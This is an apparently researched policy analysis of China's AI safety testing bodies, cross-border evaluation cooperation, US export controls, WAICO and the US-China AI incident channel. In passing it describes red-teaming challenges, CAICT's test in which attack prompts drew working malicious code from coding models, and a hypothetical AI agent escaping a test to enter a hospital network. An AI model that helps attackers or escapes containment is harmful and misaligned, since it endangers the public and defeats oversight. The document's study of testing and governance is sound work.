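Singapore has gone furthest in including China. Its 2026 red-teaming challenge brought together participants from 14 countries to look for data leaks in AI applications, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The participants found inconsistent security and weak protection in some languages. But Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA (2026), lists Concordia AI as the Chinese partner, and Concordia AI is outside the state.

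BAAI may have taken part in Singapore's earlier challenge. If so, that would be the closest a state-affiliated body has come to joint testing with a foreign government. The challenge focused on cultural and linguistic bias, according to IMDA's event page, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Testing whether a chatbot repeats stereotypes about an ethnic group is useful practice in working together, but it involves none of the secrets that make frontier testing difficult.

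China could do more without joining the network. Singapore's and South Korea's institutes have jointly tested whether AI agents can do routine office work without leaking data. CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could propose a similar joint test to Singapore, on a subject that neither government considers sensitive.

### What the US Entity List forbids

In March 2025, the US Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. Asia Society says the listing would make the institute's participation in official talks "awkward". The restrictions cover goods, software and technology that fall under US export rules. They are narrower than financial sanctions and don't prohibit all contact.

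| Activity with BAAI | Usual position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Attending a conference or discussing published research | No licence needed |
| Writing a paper for open publication | Generally no licence needed, if the partners exchange only information they are free to publish |
| Downloading BAAI's public models and benchmarks | No licence needed |
| Sending AI chips or servers | Licence needed |
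| Sharing a closed model's weights or unpublished testing software | Licence generally needed if US rules cover the item |

US export rules can also apply outside the US. A British institute could need a US licence to send BAAI an item of US origin. Universities and companies may avoid even permitted work because legal advice costs money and a mistake can bring heavy penalties.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using public models and public questions. The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, and its own CAISI later evaluated the company's GLM-5.2. Foreign institutes could also work with other members of CnAISDA, since BAAI's listing doesn't by itself restrict those members.

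These solutions don't help with closed American models. Asia Society describes a 2026 order, based on export control law, that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because of concern that attackers could bypass its safeguards. While such an order applies, a Chinese tester can't legally examine the model, even if the tester's institute isn't on the Entity List.

### Could joint testing spread dangerous knowledge?

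An evaluation of a dangerous ability can teach people how to use that ability, because the information most useful to a tester is often also the most useful to an attacker. Two institutes that compare how often a model refuses questions about nerve agents reveal very little. If they also exchange the prompts that got past its safeguards, each learns how to get dangerous answers from the model.

Mutual suspicion makes cooperation harder. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess it properly, and US officials can easily interpret this as an attempt to obtain American technology. Chinese officials see American laboratories working closely with security agencies. Some US testing is also secret. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting, and a June 2026 executive order created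 a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

Institutes can compare methods without exchanging dangerous material. Each could test its own country's models with an agreed procedure, then share the scores, the number of attempts and the amount of help the model received. They could first test the same open model on harmless tasks to check that their procedures match. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested something similar in May 2026, when she called for technical exchanges on evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises on AI risks.

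Safeguards may be easier to share than attacks. American nuclear experts and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers can get the method through the Frontier Model Forum. Asia Society thinks weapons risks could be a workable early subject for discussion between the US and China because neither wants other countries or groups to gain these abilities. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss because each government also wants to be able to carry them out.

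This reply works less well for the most serious tests. A score is of little use unless the other country trusts that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, and the testers may be unable to prove that without revealing their methods. Outside inspectors might help, but both countries would have to agree on who they were and what they could see.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, but says China won't accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the US defines alone. Foreign institutes that want China to adopt a test will probably have to let Chinese engineers help design it.

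### Who speaks for Beijing?

The first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, show why foreign officials worry about finding the right counterpart. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Asia Society faults both sides for a lack of technical expertise, noting that White House and State Department officials led the American delegation. Both accounts could be right, since a delegation can include specialists without letting them set the agenda.

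China's foreign ministry can negotiate with foreign governments but has little technical capacity of its own. It relies on outside experts, including Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, and it can't give orders to the CAC or MIIT. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory know how to test models, but neither they nor CnAISDA can promise that Beijing will act on the results.

Supporters of closer contact can reply that engineers don't need a government's full authority to compare tests. Two institutes could check whether they get the same score from the same model, and leave any promises to their ministries. American officials have not tried hard to find out what is possible. Asia Society says that they, including CAISI staff, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts. This reply is convincing for research, but an agreement to delay a dangerous model would need the support of an agency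 that can stop a release.

### WAICO and its missing technical programme

China has also created a new forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement that makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University.

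WAICO's three areas of work are access to AI for developing countries, scientific and industrial cooperation, and support for the UN, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Contributes to Global AI Governance* (2026). The plan includes joint research and technical cooperation, but model testing is not a stated priority. No Chinese technical institution has a publicly announced role in WAICO.

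Yao Xu (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, argues that developing countries need help to build their own abilities, including safety evaluation tools. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could supply such tools and train people to use them. If they did, Chinese test methods might spread to dozens of countries without going through ISO/IEC. The consequences would depend heavily on whether the tools measured frontier risk or mainly content security.

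Writing in DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks WAICO is more attractive than China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations, which were not very successful. But she wants a broader range of countries to join before she calls it a success. For frontier testing, which countries join matters more than how many, because those with the most experienced government testers, such as the UK and the US, are not founding members.

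### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The US and Chinese governments restarted official contact on AI in 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in Beijing in May, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. AI then became part of the trade talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for trade with the US, not for technology. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed it in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

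After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The White House said both sides would use "super intelligence" for AI, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice, as reported in People's Daily's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

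The planned agenda became more technical on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China would need its testing institutes for this. CAICT could explain its coding tests, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could explain its work on self-replication, but neither government has said that either institute will take part.

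The incident channel needs technical staff even more. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese company escapes from a test and enters an American hospital's network. Before the Chinese government can send a useful warning, someone has to identify the model, find out whether a person directed it, check for other copies and work out how to stop them. Without those facts, American officials might mistake an accident for an attack, a danger Xiao also raised.

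CNCERT would be a natural choice to staff the channel, because it already handles cyber emergencies. But on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This political commitment goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. Civilian institutes such as CAICT have no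 known part in it.

Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If each government named a technical lead there, the result would be modest, but American testers would gain a Chinese counterpart with a mandate from its government. None of these institutions is publicly known to have such a mandate.

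## What foreign researchers can and cannot see

Foreign governments looking for a technical counterpart in China have to judge most of these institutions by what they publish. Outsiders can read TC260's framework and repeat some of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. But they can't check most of CAICT's scores, see the test results that companies send to the CAC, or know what institutes tell their ministries in private.

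The representation view is the easiest to check, because much of its evidence comes from texts and events meant for foreigners. The control and capacity views depend partly on what happens inside the CAC's review, and outsiders know little about that beyond the written rules.

### From English papers to private advice

| Kind of output | Example | Probable reason for its treatment | What an outsider can check |
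|---|---|---|---|
| English technical papers | The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk report | Researchers want foreign readers and partners | Methods, and scores for named models |
| Bilingual frameworks | The July 2025 version of AIIA's safety commitments | The institution wants foreign governments to notice it | The wording in both languages |
| Chinese-only standards and reports | CAICT's January 2026 report on safety governance | The intended readers are Chinese companies and officials | The full text, for people who read Chinese |
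| Results without model names | CAICT's hallucination tests of 15 models | Companies take part voluntarily and don't want bad publicity | Overall patterns, but no model's score |
| Unpublished advice | Experts' suggestions for the 2023 generative AI rules | Officials want frank advice and a single public position | Only what participants later reveal |

The Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* shows how much foreigners can read into one English paper. Jack Clark of Anthropic concluded in his newsletter, Import AI, that safety concerns and results seemed similar in China and the United States despite their different political systems. His headline was that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". *China Chatbot 26*, from the China Media Project's Lingua Sinica, points out that the laboratory published the paper on the day Premier Li Qiang launched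 China's global AI governance plan. It adds that the laboratory didn't count politically sensitive answers as a hazard.

Both are right about the paper, but Clark's headline is about the whole country, where the tests that companies have to run are mostly about content. Leaving politics out of a study of severe risks isn't suspicious in itself. But the laboratory also leads a working group on safety evaluations in an association that the CAC manages, so the English paper shows only part of its safety work.

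Official bilingual texts are selective too. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published an arms control white paper in Chinese and English that linked AI to chemical risks but not to biological, nuclear or cyber ones. Concordia AI suggests that officials may have wanted to highlight a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had just co-hosted. Other Chinese government bodies had already discussed AI risks in biology and nuclear security, so a foreign reader would be wrong to infer from the omission that Beijing ignored these risks.

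Most Chinese-only documents are public, and there is no sign that anyone is hiding them from foreigners. The Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), for example, is a national standard for evaluating large models. It has an English title, but the text, which includes metrics for how well a model understands and generates content, is in Chinese. Its main users are Chinese testers, so there is little reason to pay for a translation.

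Private advice is much harder to trace. ChinAI links to an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor, described how experts shaped amendments to the 2023 generative AI rules. Zhang also said that China's regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". If laboratories do report dangers privately, outsiders who rely on published work may underestimate both what officials know about frontier risk and the state's capacity.

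The Chinese state is unusually open about which generative AI services exist. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China analysed 3,739 generative AI tools in the country's public algorithm registry and noted that a similar list for the US would be remarkable. Outsiders can use the registry to study the market, but it doesn't include the services' safety test scores.

### Why CAICT withholds model names

Most of the safety results CAICT publishes are anonymous. For example, it reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 showed a "200% surge" in harmful outputs when testers tried to induce them, but it didn't name the model. It did name DeepSeek's R1 in the results of the content security test it ran with Ant Group, and it named the developers in its coding round.

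A 200 percent increase means the rate tripled, which could be a rise from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent. A reader needs the starting rate to judge how serious the problem is, and a company choosing a model needs the model's name.

Good capability results are easier to find with names attached. AIIA also runs a benchmark called FactTesting, which had covered more than 200 models by early 2025. Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal About China's Large Language Models?* highlights two Baidu models as leaders in basic and reasoning abilities. The post doesn't show that AIIA publishes a full ranking, since Baidu had an obvious interest in publicising these results itself. Companies have no similar reason to disclose a safety failure.

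CAICT probably gets more companies to take part by promising anonymity, and it may also want to avoid telling attackers which model is weakest. Security is a less convincing reason for anonymity when the models are open, because attackers can download and test them. Anonymity removes most of the public pressure on a company to fix its model.

### Reconstructing one CAICT evaluation

CAICT's July 2025 test of coding models is its best-documented safety evaluation. An outsider can combine CAICT's description of its questions with the summaries by Concordia AI and Jeffrey Ding, but still can't repeat the test:

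| Part of the test | What these accounts contain | What is missing from them |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | More than 15,000 items, nine programming languages, 13 attack methods | The full set of prompts |
| Model names | Nine Qwen models, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek | Which grade most of the models received |
| Scoring | Four risk grades and the number of models in each | The cut-offs between grades, and the weight given to faulty code compared with malicious code |
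| Raw results | Overall percentages for two of the three kinds of task, and test results for the two high-risk models | The models' answers, overall percentages for the third kind of task, and test results for the other 13 models |

Only four of the 15 models were rated low or "controllable" risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. There is no such minimum for DeepSeek or Zhipu, because either company's models could all be among the four.

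The overall percentages are harder to interpret. CAICT reported that people without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. If each of the 15 models had the same number of attempts, all of them could have helped about a third of the time, or ten could have helped in 10 percent of attempts and the other five in 78 percent. The average alone doesn't show whether the whole industry has a problem or a few models need urgent work.

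Some of the missing details may be in the Chinese original. Identifying it takes some care because Concordia describes a 58-page report and Ding describes a 40-page PDF, though both date it to November 2025.

CAICT has good reasons to withhold the prompts, since attackers could use them and developers could train their models to pass. Neither reason applies to the cut-offs between grades. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its yellow lines along with scores for named models, so outsiders could find mistakes in its conclusions.

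Foreigners can also test open Chinese models themselves. CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model 22 days after its release, and judged it probably the most capable open model at the time. A similar study of the 15 coding models that CAICT graded would show how risky they are, but not whether the grades were sensible. These tests depend on Chinese companies continuing to release open models. In October 2026, Concordia judged in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end those releases.

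### Ding's check on three benchmarks

A public benchmark should let outsiders follow safety over time, provided that someone keeps testing new models. In mid-2025 Ding checked three Chinese ones for ChinAI:

| Benchmark | Developer | First released | What Ding found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group | September 2023 | Last updated in January 2024 |
| Flames | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University | November 2023 | Last updated in December 2023 |
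| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT and AIIA | April 2024 | New results every quarter |

In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine that also handle other media. It didn't attribute the scores to companies, so outsiders could see that testing continued but couldn't follow any one company's progress.

Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh for the other two. Developers can run a published benchmark privately, and SuperCLUE had released a separate security benchmark with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Shanghai laboratory had also moved on to other work. Soon after Ding's check, it published its tests of 18 models, work far more relevant to frontier risk than Flames. An inactive web page is therefore weak evidence that an institution has stopped working on safety.

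Ding has followed CAICT's benchmark since it began, but he missed its coding tests at first. Readers who don't know Chinese are likely to miss much more.

### What companies disclose

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, published a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, gives the main figures:

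- For 31 releases (3.6 percent), SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model.
- Nine of those 31 (1.1 percent of all releases) had the result at or before launch.
- For 813 releases, it found no safety disclosure at all.

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably had some safety information but no result for the specific model.

The count is strong evidence that outsiders can't check most Chinese models using what their developers publish. It is much weaker evidence about how often companies test, because they may test privately. For instance, many public chatbots launched since 2023 must have gone through the self-assessment that the CAC requires, and companies submit those results to the regulator but don't have to publish them.

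Private testing for dangerous abilities is more doubtful. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek runs such tests before each release but doesn't publicise them. The post puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests below one in five. A foreign government could not rely on either the claim or the estimate.

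The percentage also depends on what counts as a release. A simple count gives a small variant the same weight as a company's most powerful model, although a few well-documented flagship models would matter more than hundreds of undocumented minor ones. This count also goes back to 2021, before developers anywhere routinely published tests for frontier risk. The overall figure doesn't show differences between companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers' safety practices, found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

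CAICT publishes scores anonymously, which may contribute to the low figure because readers can't match the scores to models. Publishing the names, with the companies' consent, could improve the public record without new tests.

The timing of disclosure matters most for open models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that a developer needs to find dangerous abilities before releasing such a model, because it can't take the model back afterwards. A company that tests privately may still avoid a dangerous release, but outsiders can't know whether it did.

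### A few people do much of the translating

Foreigners who don't read Chinese depend on a small group of translators and analysts, whose interests affect what they cover. ChinAI is largely the work of one professor, and its readers vote on which articles he translates. SESEC reports on standards committees, drafts and market access. The Carnegie Endowment's analysts focus on policy and catastrophic risk. DigiChina publishes translations and expert commentary, and also worked on Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, about companies that release open models.

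Concordia AI provides the most regular English coverage of Chinese work on frontier risk. Its newsletter's archive lists 12 posts from 22 May to 29 October 2026, and Gabriel Wagner wrote or co-wrote all eight that have a byline. Concordia also takes part in the work it covers, having co-written the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework and joined WG9. It still reports unflattering facts, such as that CAICT's November 2025 report does not discuss biological or nuclear risks. Its position probably affects which work it chooses to cover more than how it reports that work, because an organisation devoted to frontier safety looks for frontier safety work.

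The same people also contribute to sources that look independent. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia and Scott Singer of Carnegie both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This overlap is understandable because expert knowledge of the subject is scarce. But when the same claim appears in a newsletter, a think-tank paper and an international report, all three may rely on one analyst's judgement.

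Partial translation causes other errors. In ChinAI, Ding presented the first half of CAICT's January 2026 governance report (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*) and wrote that, as far as he had read, its only reference to the safety benchmark concerned hallucination. The Chinese text also describes the benchmark as a content security test, and its contents page lists a diagram of the benchmark's second version. Ding said clearly that he hadn't finished the report, but anyone who repeats his remark without that caveat will misdescribe CAICT's work.

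Summaries can also make a document sound more authoritative than it is. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia's Brian Tse, refers to "national AI safety standards" that explicitly address catastrophic risks, including loss of control. This probably refers to TC260's framework, which is neither a standard nor binding.

#### Errors caused by *anquan*

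The word *anquan* makes several of these problems worse. In Secrss' bilingual copy of the AIIA commitments, the English title has "security and safety" for the single Chinese word. Three kinds of mistake are common risks:

- Someone who searches only for "AI safety" may miss a relevant document whose translator chose "security".
- A total for "AI safety standards" may include standards on data protection and ordinary cybersecurity, making work on frontier risk look larger than it is.
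- A test of a coding model's *anquan* could check whether its code has bugs, whether it helps attackers, or both, as in CAICT's 2025 round.

Translations of other terms also differ. IAPS translated a phrase in CAICT's first benchmark as "appeals for rights", while Ding translated it as "appeal for power", which sounds much more like a test for loss of control.

#### Is there a bias towards English-language work?

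Chinese institutes seem to follow foreign research more closely than foreigners follow theirs. CAICT's January report cites work by OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and a German cybersecurity centre. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a researcher who trained AI agents in China telling visitors that the team took some of its cues on safety from METR. One researcher's remark isn't evidence about a whole industry, but visits like this can reveal influences that a company's publications don't mention.

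No study appears to measure how much Chinese safety work foreigners translate, cover or cite. Concordia's counts of technical papers measure how much Chinese researchers produce, not who reads it. A simple study could list everything that CAICT, TC260 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in one year, then record which items have an English version and which foreign researchers cite. It would also need to sort the items by subject, because the bias matters most if frontier risk work reaches foreign readers much more often than work on content security.
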